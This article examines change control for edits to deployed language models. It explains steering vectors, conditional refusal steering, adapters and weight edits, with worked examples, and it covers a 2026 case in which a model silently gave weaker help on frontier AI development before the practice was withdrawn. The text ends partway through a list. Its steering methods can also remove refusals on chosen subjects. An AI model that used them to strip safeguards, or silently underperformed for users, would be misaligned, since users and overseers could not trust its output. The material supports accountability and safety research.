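# Change control and accountability for edits to the internals of deployed AI models

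## Deployed models and software change control

Change control is the procedure by which an organisation proposes, assesses, approves, tests, records and, if necessary, reverses a change to a running system. Banks, airlines and software firms have used it for decades, mostly for program code and computer settings. Companies that offer large language models (AI systems that produce text and code in reply to written requests) also change their systems while people are using them. They retrain a model, reword its standing instructions or put a new filter in front of it. They can also directly alter the numbers inside the model, and make the alteration take effect only when a chosen subject comes up. Ordinary change control is poorly suited to these direct edits.

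### The parts of a hosted model

Training sets a language model's weights, a very large collection of stored numbers that determine how the model computes. When a request arrives, software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In the simplest case, a layer multiplies a list x by a table of weights W and passes on the product Wx. The numbers computed in the layers are the model's activations, which depend on the input and last only while the model processes it. At the end, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software picks one with a high score, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Weights and activations make up the model's internals, and an engineer can change either. Changing W is a weight edit, which affects every user until someone changes W back.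 Adding chosen numbers to Wx is steering, which the software must repeat for each request.

The provider stores the weights in a file and copies it to every machine that serves the model. In 2024 some users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that tens of thousands of identical servers were all loading the same frozen file and that he saw no way for the model to drift, according to a copy of the reply on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. But people who use a hosted model, which runs on the provider's machines and which they reach over the internet, never deal with the weights file alone.

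Serving software sits between the user and the model's weight file. A system prompt, a block of standing instructions, is placed before the user's input. Classifiers, usually smaller models, screen requests and answers and can block or redirect them. A router decides which machine, and sometimes which model, handles a request. Sampling settings control the choice among high-scoring tokens. A provider may also attach an adapter, a small set of extra trained weights that it can add or remove without changing the main file. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a documentation page for programmers, the weights behind a given model name stay fixed, but the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, occasionally with minor effects on behaviour. Anthropic also promises on that page not to update the "configuration" of an existing name, so "configuration" must not include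 the classifiers.

What a user knows as "the model" is therefore a set of components, and the provider can change one without changing the others. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts these changes by layer. The model layer includes weight updates and quantization, which means storing weights at lower numerical precision. The system layer includes changes to prompts, classifiers, routing, search tools and the computing budget for each answer. At the surface, a company's chatbot and its API (the interface through which other companies' software calls the model) may behave differently under one name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) cites an example of a system-layer change: on 1 July 2026, Anthropic put its model Claude Fable 5 back into service with a new safety filter and the same weights.

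Changes around the weights can do real damage. In spring 2026 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained for weeks that its work had deteriorated. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company's engineers traced the trouble to three separate changes:

- On 4 March they lowered the default reasoning effort, which sets how long the model works on a problem before it answers, from high to medium.
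- On 26 March they shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had stood idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so that new answers no longer drew on the reasons for earlier steps.
- On 16 April they added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of answers. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the complaints to changes made outside the model's weights, which stayed the same. Each change reached different users at different times, so the problems looked like a general, erratic decline, and the engineers could not reproduce them at first.

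The provider, here Anthropic, develops a model and offers it to others. A deployer is an organisation that uses the provider's model in its own product or work, such as a bank that uses it to answer customers' questions. The end user types the question, often without knowing which company's model is replying. Regulators set duties for providers and deployers and may demand evidence that they have met them. One company can hold two roles, as Anthropic does when it builds Claude Code on its own models. When the provider and deployer are different companies, responsibility and control are split between them. In Facchini's example, an investment fund that screens start-ups with a hosted model must answer for the decisions, while the provider decides when the model changes.

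### How a bank changes its payment software

Suppose a bank wants its payment software to hold any transfer above £5,000 to a new recipient for one hour, so that fraud checks have time to run. Under change control, a programmer may not write the new rule straight into the live system. The payments team first files a request that describes the change and the reason for it. Staff who know the system then assess the impact by checking which other programs read the payment queue, whether payroll will stall, and whether the delay gives attackers an opening. A group with authority over the system, which many firms call a change board, approves the request, sends it back or turns it down. Under a rule called separation of duties, the person who makes a change may not approve it.

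Testers then run the new code on a copy of the system, using made-up payments. Only operators with the right permissions can release it, and they do so at a quiet hour. Someone writes a change record, which states what the bank changed, who did it and why, who approved it, and how the tests came out. The bank also keeps the old version, so if salaries fail to arrive the next morning, it can return the system to its earlier state (a rollback).

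*Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (Johnson, Dempsey and colleagues, 2019), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes much the same sequence, except that testing comes before final approval so that the board can see the results. The process starts from a baseline, which is a specification of the system that the organisation has formally agreed and may alter only through change control. The organisation divides the system into parts that it labels and tracks separately. A finer division gives more control but requires more administration. The organisation can approve some routine changes in advance, such as a vendor's security patches, though staff still test and document them. After release, someone checks that what went live matches what the board approved.

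Some changes are too urgent to wait for a board, such as when an on-call engineer has to fix a flaw that thieves are using to drain accounts. The NIST guide provides for a faster review in these cases, and for analyzing, testing and approving afterward any change made outside the normal process. Without that later review, people could easily avoid the board by labeling a change an emergency.

Software change control has a mixed record. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed technology changes that financial firms made in 2019. According to figures that the law firm Pinsent Masons took from the review, 1.6% of the changes caused an incident, for a total of more than 13,700 incidents. The failure rate was 1.5% for emergency changes and 3.8% for major changes. Those rates imply that major changes were about 8% of the total and caused about 19% of the incidents. The FCA attributed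 a quarter of all high-severity incidents to failed technology changes.

Approval boards approved over 90% of the major changes that the FCA examined, and in some firms the board had not rejected any, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). This may be partly because weak proposals are dropped before they reach a board. Even so, outsiders have little reason to think that a board checks what it approves if it never rejects anything.

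### Why model edits strain the practice

Conventional software can also fail because of a small change, such as a one-character error in a payment system. But an engineer can list the functions that call the altered code and concentrate tests there. No comparable list exists for a model, because it uses largely the same weights for every answer, whatever the subject. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) checks nine models for single weights on which their performance critically depends.

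Repairs can also be small. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), researchers damaged one table of weights in a copy of a model with 27 billion weights and had the model look for the fault. It singled out a table whose largest weight was 1,397 times the typical one, compared with at most 162 times in any other table. It repaired the damage with a rule that reduced outlying weights in 20 tables, changing 0.013% of the weights in them. These cases involve gross damage and its repair, which are cruder than a deliberate change in how a model treats one subject. They still show that an edit should not be exempt from review just because it changes few weights.

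Edits to a model are harder to review than edits to ordinary software. Software reviewers read a "diff", the list of lines that differ between the old version and the new. The diff for the bank's payment rule might be five lines long and include the £5,000 figure. The equivalent for a model is a list of numbers before and after the edit, possibly millions of entries long, with no labels such as "fraud" or "politeness".

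*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes a script that condenses a weight change into one page by calculating which tokens the change affects most. For one update, a row of the page showed that the update favoured "invalid" where the model was about to write "test", the ending of every host name (a computer's network name) in its example tasks. A reader who knew about those host names could infer that the updated model would get them wrong. Most of the other rows listed punctuation and fragments of code that harmless updates also shift, and the page did not show how large the change was. The method clearly helps, but the reviewer must already have some idea of what to look for.

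Faults in readable code can also escape review. The Claude Code bug of 26 March got past several human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic's engineers needed over a week to find and confirm the cause. They could then point to the faulty code and correct it. An engineer who has traced a change in behaviour to a few thousand altered weights can undo the alteration, but may be unable to explain why it had that effect. ISACA, a professional association for information-systems auditors, lists "silent logic shifts" among the risks of changing AI models, in which a model behaves differently after retraining and no clear documentation explains why.

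The bank controls when its payment software changes, because the bank installs the updates. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) point out in *Test Before You Deploy* that programmers expect the same control over outside software they build on. The maker numbers each version, and the customer tests a new one and decides whether to adopt it. But the provider of a hosted model can change it without changing its name or address. Abraham and Bucknall call this a silent update if it materially affects the behaviour users see and the provider does not disclose it. An undisclosed change to a safety classifier counts, even if the model's weights stay the same.

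Deployers can partly protect themselves by version pinning, which means continuing to use one fixed, named version. However, some names refer to whichever release the provider currently serves. DeepSeek, a Chinese provider, served ten documented releases under the name "deepseek-chat" over nineteen months. Even a pinned version gives limited assurance. Facchini had OpenAI's GPT-4.1, under the same dated name, judge the same start-up pitch 5,400 times in September 2025 and 5,400 times a year later, varying only the founder's name and university. The extra money for graduates of elite universities shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and a preference for founders with French names, 0.30 in the earlier round, disappeared. The overall pattern differed significantly between the two years, although no single effect survived the strictest statistical correction. Facchini could not tell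 from the answers alone whether OpenAI had altered the serving software or the model.

The problem is not limited to one company. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 API endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and detected likely undisclosed changes, even to models whose weights were public.

*Change Management Procedure* (Stow, 2024), written for one bank, requires evaluation and approval before any addition, deletion or modification to systems and software, and before the bank takes on any new vendor or service. Under such a rule, the bank would approve a hosted model once, when it signs up. The provider could then change the model without the bank's board ever reviewing the change. Facchini examined the terms of six firms and found no contract that guarantees a stable model or advance notice of changes.

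For the payment rule, one organisation holds the request, the approval, the test results, the record and the old version. For a hosted model, the provider holds all of these, and the bank, its customers and its regulator know only what the provider shares. Change control for a hosted model therefore has to establish who may edit the internals of a model in service, who other than the editor checks the edit and how they can do so if nobody can read it, what the record must contain, and whom the provider must tell.

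## How a concept-triggered edit works

A concept-triggered edit combines a change to the model's computation with a trigger that determines when the change applies. The edit can change the activations, an adapter or the weights. The trigger may be a comparison between two lists of numbers inside the model, or a separate classifier that reads the conversation. Some weight edits need no separate trigger, because the altered weights have little effect unless the concept comes up.

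### Making a steering vector

Suppose an engineer wants a model to refuse more requests. The engineer collects two sets of examples, one in which the model refuses and one in which it complies, runs both through the model and records the activations at one layer. Averaging each set and subtracting gives the steering vector:

steering vector = (mean activation when refusing) − (mean activation when complying)

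A real layer computes thousands of activations for each token, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the refusals produce the activations (2, 5) and (4, 7), which average (3, 6), and the compliant replies produce (1, 3) and (5, 5), which average (3, 4). The vector is the difference between the averages, (0, 2). The first activation has the same average in both cases, so the vector doesn't change it. The second is higher by 2 on average when the model refuses.

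Engineers usually write such a vector as a direction, v = (0, 1), multiplied by a strength, α = 2, so that they can adjust the strength separately. While the model works on a new request, the serving software adds the result to the activations h at the chosen layer:

h' = h + α · v

The later layers then compute from h' instead of h. If α is too small, the output doesn't visibly change, and if it is too large, the output stops making sense.

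In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built an edit from only one pair of examples. They subtracted a model's activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the difference to its activations while it completed the sentence "I hate you because". The steered model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". In another test, they steered GPT-2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model, toward weddings. Steering at the most effective layer raised the share of continuations that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%.

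Choosing the examples is harder than doing the subtraction. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) kept the method of adding the vector fixed and varied only which text, and which point in that text, the activations came from. Across three models and four families of tasks, this substantially changed how often steering worked. Text that displays the wanted behaviour was not necessarily a good source. It mattered more whether the activations reflected what the model was about to do. A reviewer can therefore learn little from a file of numbers labelled "refusal vector" without also knowing the examples, the layer and the point in the text that the activations came from.

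### Golden Gate Claude, an edit that was always on

A steering direction can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to break activations down into "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this technique to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity* and found a feature that became active whenever the model processed a mention or a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge.

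That same week in May 2024, Anthropic turned this feature up and let the public talk to the modified model for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, a question about how to spend $10 produced a suggestion to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and a request for a love story produced one about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Simon Willison reported in a blog post, also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, that when he asked for names for a pet pelican, the first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

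Anthropic distinguished the edit from a system prompt that tells a model to pretend, and from fine-tuning, which trains a model further on new examples. The company called it "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations. The change was precise in that it raised one feature out of millions, but the bridge then appeared in answers to most questions.

Golden Gate Claude was easy to distinguish from the ordinary product. Users had to click a picture of the bridge to reach it, the page described it as a research demonstration, and a single question was usually enough to reveal the edit. A concept-triggered edit is harder to detect by asking questions. Someone who never raises the chosen subject gets ordinary answers, and someone who does raise it may have no unedited answer for comparison. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with a hidden safeguard that users did not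 opt into.

Anthropic also noted in 2024 that the same techniques could change the strength of features related to dangerous code, criminal activity or deception. An edit that changes every answer is of little use for such purposes.

### Adding a condition

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) added the missing condition, which determines when a refusal vector is applied. When the vector was always on, a small model refused to name two countries that use the euro. With the condition in place, the model answered, although it wrongly listed the European Union as the first country.

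Their method, conditional activation steering or CAST, uses two vectors. The behaviour vector v is an ordinary steering vector. The condition vector c stands for a subject, such as hate speech, and the researchers extract it in much the same way, from prompts that are about the subject and prompts that are not. The rule is:

h' = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · α · v

Here proj_c h is the projection of h onto c, the part of h that lies along c. The function sim is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their magnitudes. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The function f equals 1 if the similarity is above a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise.

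If c = (1, 0), v = (0, 1), α = 2 and θ = 0.5, and a request produces h = (3, 4), then the projection of h onto c is (3, 0). The similarity between h and this projection is (3 × 3 + 4 × 0) / (5 × 3) = 0.6, where 5 and 3 are their lengths. This is above θ, so f = 1 and the software adds 2 × (0, 1) to h, which gives (3, 6).

Another request produces h = (1, 4). Its projection is (1, 0), its length is √17, or about 4.12, and the similarity is 1/4.12, or about 0.24. Now f = 0, so the activations stay at (1, 4) and the model computes exactly what it would have without the edit.

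The threshold determines which conversations the edit affects. At θ = 0.7, neither request triggers the edit. At θ = 0.2, both do, and (1, 4) becomes (1, 6). The two vectors are the same at every threshold, so a reviewer who approved them without seeing the threshold would not know what the edit does.

The direction of the comparison matters just as much. For each model, Lee and colleagues ran an automated search for the layer, threshold and direction that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. For Hermes 2 Pro, the search selected layer 7, where harmful prompts scored lower than harmless ones, and the edit took effect when the similarity fell below 0.048. Changing "<" to ">" would have made the edit apply to all the other prompts instead. A reviewer could easily read that one-character diff, but would need test results to tell which version refuses the harmful requests.

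Once the condition is met, the software adds the behaviour vector for the rest of the reply. The model's own output can also meet the condition, so an edit can start partway through an answer to a question that did not meet it.

#### What CAST achieved

Lee and colleagues built the refusal vector from 10,000 contrasting pairs, made by combining 100 instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal or a compliant reply. For the condition vector, they had a model write 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with a harmless instruction. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the examples vary most, instead of subtracting averages. Most of the experiments took less than an hour to repeat, and none altered a model's weights.

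They then tested the edited models on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they had not used to build the vectors. With CAST, Hermes 2 Pro refused 83.3% of the harmful prompts, up from 19.3%, and 2.4% of the harmless ones, up from 1.0%. Qwen 1.5 Chat's refusals rose from 45.8% to 90.7% on harmful prompts and from zero to 2.2% on harmless ones. Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained for safety in the usual way, refused 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones. So an edit that anyone with access to the activations could build in an afternoon roughly matched a safety-trained model of the time, though the edited Hermes still failed to refuse about one in six harmful prompts.

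Lee and colleagues also combined conditions. A rule can add refusals when a request concerns hate speech or legal opinions, or refuse everything not about health, which would suit a medical assistant. Subtracting the behaviour vector instead of adding it removes refusals on a subject. The same method can therefore add a safeguard for one subject and remove it for another, and the two edits would look almost identical in a settings file.

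Confining a model to hate-speech prompts worked better than confining it to prompts about legal opinions, because the hate-speech prompts were further in meaning from the other prompts in the test. A provider can therefore expect a trigger to be less reliable for a subject that overlaps with others, such as advice on a tenancy dispute, than for one with its own vocabulary.

### From a switch to a dial

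CAST is either on or off. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replaced the switch with a dial. Their method, DSAS, puts a small classifier at each steered layer. For every token, the classifier estimates the probability that the activations belong with examples of the unwanted behaviour, and the software scales the steering by that probability. For a simple steering vector the rule becomes:

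h' = h + g(h) · α · v

where g(h) can take any value between 0 and 1. In the earlier example, if the classifier gives (3, 4) a probability of 0.9, the result is (3, 5.8). If it gives (1, 4) a probability of 0.2, the result is (1, 4.4), where CAST would have changed nothing.

The trigger log records each occasion on which the edit took effect. An edit that is either on or off can be logged as a yes or a no. But if the edit's strength varies, nearly every token gets at least a little steering, so someone has to decide how much counts as taking effect.

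The classifiers need little data. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used 32 toxic sentences, 32 non-toxic sentences to steer toward and another 32 as controls, whose activations the edit should leave unchanged. They compared how often three models produced toxic text under different methods, and limited how much capability each method could sacrifice. A method could raise perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, by at most 5%, and lower the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by at most 3%. The table gives the lowest toxicity, in per cent, that some of the methods reached within those limits.

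| Model | Unmodified | CAST | Mean-difference vector, always on | Same vector with DSAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion weights) | 25.50 | 11.46 | 13.67 | 8.64 |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion weights) | 18.53 | 14.07 | 4.51 | 3.48 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion weights) | 29.39 | 11.13 | 14.19 | 9.79 |

DSAS improved on the always-on vector in all three models, but CAST did not. In Gemma 2, CAST left three times as much toxic text as the always-on vector. A poor trigger can do more harm than good, and a method that works in one model may not work well in another.

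To target a single concept, which is narrower than toxicity, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used bananas as a harmless stand-in. They wrote 32 sentences about bananas, 32 refusals and 32 similarly structured control sentences on other subjects, such as one giving the scientific name of the domestic cat. Then they had a model continue a story about a monkey that loves bananas. One edited version wrote about pieces of cheese instead, and another about apples and oranges. Given the opening of a fairy tale about an old man in a forest, the versions with DSAS continued the story about him, but two of the three versions with always-on vectors switched to computer code.

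The researchers had steered toward refusals, but in these examples the edited models changed the subject instead. A user would have seen a slightly odd story about a monkey and cheese, with no message that an edit had been triggered. Whether users can tell that a concept-triggered edit has been triggered therefore depends partly on what the steering produces, and the provider has to check that.

### Steering fewer numbers

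Both CAST and DSAS add the whole vector once they act, even to activations unrelated to the concept. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) adds two further gates that work on each position in the activation list separately.

Two gates limit which positions the software can change. The first, set in advance, uses the estimated chance that an unwanted example has a higher value at a given position than a wanted one. A chance of one half means that the position carries no information about the concept. With 700 examples of each kind, this gate keeps only positions whose chance is below about 0.39 or above about 0.61. The second gate applies while the model is writing. It lets the software change a position only if its current value is more typical of the unwanted examples than of the wanted ones.

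Google's 4-billion-weight Gemma-3 produced toxic text in 6.52% of continuations without steering. Under the same kind of limit on capability loss, CAST lowered the rate to 3.70%, DSAS to 3.52%, and DSAS with the GAPS gates to 0.48%. With the gates, the model's exam score fell from 0.586 to 0.569, a 2.9% drop that nearly reached the 3% limit. In Qwen-3, a smaller model, adding the gates to DSAS lowered the rate from 4.06% to 2.32%.

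Results were weaker for single concepts, a case closer to what a provider would want from an edit aimed at one subject. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to remove seven concepts, including football, churches and balloons, and had another model judge whether each continuation still referred to the concept. In Gemma-3, CAST cut references to an average of 65% of their unedited level, and adding the GAPS gates lowered this to 49%. A stronger edit would remove more references but would exceed the capability budget.

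The direction of steering can also vary. In *IDEEA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) sort the wanted and unwanted examples into two to six clusters each, pair the clusters and compute a direction for each pair. For each input, the software picks the direction that best fits the current activations. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers by an average of 9.9%, and by up to 23.5%, over the best method with a fixed direction.

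These refinements make steering more selective but give a reviewer more settings to check, and changing any setting changes how the model behaves. CAST's basic settings are two vectors, a strength, a threshold and a choice of layers. DSAS adds a classifier for every steered layer, GAPS adds statistics for every position, and IDEEA replaces one direction with several.

### Adapters that a classifier switches on

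Steering adds the same fixed numbers, or a scaled version of them, whatever the layer was computing. An adapter can do more, because its output depends on the input in ways that training has shaped. In the most common design, the engineer leaves a layer's table of weights W as it is and trains two narrow tables, A and B. The layer then computes:

Wx + BAx

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If A and B are each eight numbers wide, the adapter for that layer holds 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many.

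To make the adapter depend on a concept, the provider puts a classifier in front of it. If the classifier flags a request as concerning the chosen subject, the serving software adds BAx to Wx. For all other requests it computes only Wx, and the model behaves exactly as before.

SERAC, a 2022 system for updating a model's knowledge, works similarly. It leaves the original weights unchanged and sends requests that involve a rewritten fact through a separate set of weights. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) notes that SERAC's developers had shown it working for up to 75 edits.

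The classifier and the adapter are separate components, and different teams may maintain them. Retraining the classifier would change which users get the altered model, even if nobody touched the adapter. A provider can instead compute W + BA once and save the result as the new W. The change is then part of the weights file, with no separate adapter, and it applies to every request.

### Editing the weights directly

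A weight edit can respond to a concept without a classifier. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, a method that changes one fact at a time. After the paper's example edit, the model's output placed the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, in Paris.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" (Meng et al., 2022) first looks for the place where a model retrieves a fact. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on a sentence about the Space Needle, added noise to the subject's name so that the model lost the answer, "Seattle", and then restored the original activations one at a time to find which ones brought it back. Over 1,000 factual statements, the decisive step tended to occur in the middle layers, while the model processed the last token of the subject's name.

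ROME treats one table of weights in those layers as a lookup table. The input, called the key, is a list of numbers that represents the subject, and the output is a list that represents what the model associates with the subject. ROME computes a new output that makes the model answer "Paris", then makes the smallest suitable change to the table so that the same key produces that output.

Suppose the table W has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it returns its input unchanged, and the key for the Space Needle is (1, 0). The output is then (1, 0), which stands for Seattle. If (1, 2) stands for Paris, the edit only has to change the second row from (0, 1) to (2, 1). The key (1, 0) now produces (1, 2), while an unrelated key, (0, 1), still produces (0, 1).

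The edit has no threshold, though, so every input that resembles the key gets some of the change. For example, an input of (1, 4), which shares a little of the key's direction, used to come out unchanged and now comes out as (1, 6). The full method reduces this interference by using statistics from a sample of Wikipedia text to identify which inputs are common and so worth protecting.

In experiments by Meng, Bau and colleagues, ROME produced the requested answer for 99.8% of the facts in a test set of 10,000. But it makes one edit at a time, and when the same group applied 10,000 edits in succession to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, only 21.0% of the new answers held. Their later method, MEMIT, calculates many edits together and spreads them over several layers (six in GPT-J). Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues report that 96.7% of 10,000 edits then worked, and 89.7% still worked when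 the question was rephrased. Accuracy on unrelated facts fell only slightly, from 27.0% to 26.6%. Adding facts with MEMIT one after another is riskier. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that other stored facts then begin to change too.

An edit made with ROME or MEMIT takes effect when someone mentions its subject, such as the Space Needle, and the altered weights produce a different result. This matters for change control because no classifier runs, so the software has no trigger event to log. To record which conversations the edit affected, a provider would have to build a separate detector for the subject.

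In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) tries to keep edits from affecting other subjects by training models whose units each respond to a nameable concept. Some units respond only when two concepts occur together, so an engineer can write an edit for the combination. In the deeper layers, edits to these models were up to 184 times more local than comparable edits to a conventional model. Training models this way would make edits easier to review, but providers would have to do it from the start.

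### Turning a steering vector into a weight edit

Steering and weight editing overlap. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026), for example, converts a steering vector into permanent changes to the weights. The reason is partly practical, because fast serving software is designed to run the same fixed sequence of calculations for every request, and steering interrupts that sequence.

Steer2Edit starts with a steering vector and gives each small component of the model a score, g, for how closely its average output aligns with that vector. The score ranges from −1 (directly opposite) to 1 (the same direction). The method strengthens components with high scores, weakens those with strongly negative scores, and leaves those with scores near zero unchanged. If the cutoff is 0.2 and the scaling factor is 0.8, a component with a score of 0.6 gets an edit of (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.5, one with −0.6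 gets −0.5, and one with 0.1 gets no edit.

Each edit takes the form λ · v · kᵀ, where λ is the size just calculated, v is the steering direction and k is a direction in the component's input. For an input h, the edit changes the component's output by λ(k · h) along v, so the change is large when h lines up with k and zero when h is at right angles to it. As with ROME, the condition for triggering the edit is built into this calculation. The method chooses k so that the edit acts most on inputs to which the component already responded.

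Sun and colleagues compared their editing method, Steer2Edit, with three kinds of steering at equal performance on unrelated tasks. Steer2Edit beat the best of the three by 17.2% on refusing harmful requests under attack, by 9.8% on truthfulness and by 12.2% on shortening a model's reasoning. The edits for safety and truthfulness mainly changed a small number of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, while the edits for shorter reasoning were spread over many layers.

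The method produces an ordinary weights file that runs on standard software, with no separate vector or extra step. Sun and colleagues warn that people could use the method to remove safeguards, and that edited models may circulate without clear provenance. A company could also lose track of an edit internally. One team might approve a steering vector as a temporary, removable measure, and another might later convert it into weights to save computing time. Unless the change record covers that conversion, nobody looking at the final file would know that the vector had existed.

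### Four places to make a change

To stop a model from discussing a subject, a provider could add a sentence to the system prompt, steer the activations, attach an adapter or edit the weights, often with similar effect. The prompt is the only one a reviewer can simply read, but Lee and colleagues found that in most categories, prompting was less reliable than CAST at confining a model to one subject.

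The route also affects what the provider can truthfully tell customers. A provider that promised only to keep the weights fixed could add a steering vector or a separate adapter and still keep that promise. The table assumes a hosted model, where outsiders see only the answers.

| Type of change | Where it sits | Does it alter the weights file? | How fast the provider can switch it on or off | Who would normally notice |
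|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt change | In text that the serving software places before the user's input | No | From the next request | Staff who can read the system prompt; users only if answers change visibly |
| Steering vector | In a small file or setting that the serving software loads; a conditional version also needs a trigger | No | From the next request, or partway through an answer if a trigger controls it | Engineers who maintain the serving software; a check of the weights file would miss it |
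| Adapter | In a separate file of extra weights, often with a classifier in front | No, unless the provider merges it into the main weights | From the next request if the adapter is already in memory; otherwise after loading | Staff who can see which adapters are loaded; a check of the main weights file would miss it |
| Weight edit | In the model's own weights | Yes | After every server has loaded the new file; reversal needs the old file or an exact record of the difference | Staff who compare the file with an earlier copy; users only if they raise the affected subject and know what the model used to answer |

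## The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of vetted partners and Claude Fable 5 for the general public. Both run on the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic designed one of Fable 5's safeguards to take effect without notifying the user, and announced within two days that it would replace that safeguard.

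### What Anthropic disclosed at launch

In the launch announcement, Anthropic described a safeguard for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. When a classifier flagged a request as involving one of these subjects, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's promise to inform users "whenever this occurs" and its early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no such fallback.

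A fourth subject was "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Anthropic's examples were systems for pretraining (a model's first and largest round of training), infrastructure for spreading training over many machines, and the design of specialised chips. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, posted on the forum LessWrong the next day, points out that the launch announcement omitted this subject. Anthropic described the subject in Section 1.5 of the system card, a 319-page report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards.

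Anthropic has since rewritten Section 1.5, but several people had already quoted the original. In the extract that Willison (2026) posted on 10 June, Anthropic wrote that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would keep answering, less effectively, rather than fall back to a different model. Anthropic said the safeguards would use "methods such as" prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), which usually produces an adapter. The extract in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post by the blogger thezvi, continues for a few more sentences and includes Anthropic's expectation of "minimal behavioral impact" apart from the intended loss of effectiveness.

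Anthropic said it used the safeguard to avoid speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but it argued that a technical safeguard would also hold back those most willing to break the terms.

Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic concluded that the model was still well below the company's own engineers at AI research and development. That finding is compatible with the safeguard, since a tool can speed up a rival's engineers without being able to replace them, though thezvi sees a tension between the two. Section 1.5 contained no estimate of how much help the safeguard would withhold.

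Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If "traffic" means requests, that is three in every 10,000, but the share could have been much higher for the organisations concerned. If they sent 0.1% of all requests and accounted for all the affected ones, a deliberately weakened model would have handled 30% of their requests (0.03/0.1). If they were heavy users who sent 3% of all requests, the share would have been 1%. Anthropic did not give the figures needed to choose between these cases or explain how it arrived at the estimate.

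### Withdrawal within two days

Critics found the passage within hours. They included opponents of Anthropic's closed approach and AI safety experts who usually side with the company, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the safeguard "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research.

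The safeguard also affected researchers whose work may never have triggered it. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes conversations with many of its author's friends in AI safety research. Almost none of them could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, so they were very hesitant to use Fable 5 at all.

Anthropic soon told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson apologised and said that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". In a longer statement from its account for programmers, which Willison copied on 11 June, Anthropic explained that a hidden safeguard could be narrower and quicker to launch because users could not probe it. From then on, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 or, on the API, return a reason for the refusal. Anthropic warned that the visible version would flag more harmless requests. It kept the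 restriction on frontier LLM development, which Willison would have preferred it to lift.

Anthropic announced the reversal two days after the launch, but the hidden safeguard may have lasted longer. The company wrote that visible fallback would begin "this week" and that one part of the API would follow a few days later. It did not say when the hidden interventions stopped.

### The changelog as a change record

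The revised *System Card* (2026) from Anthropic opens with a changelog, which is the closest thing to a public change record for the safeguard. The entry for 11 June has seven items. The first six include a credit for an outside contributor, corrected labels on some figures and a switch to American spelling. In the seventh, Anthropic states that it has "updated the behavior of these safeguards" and lists four changes to the text:

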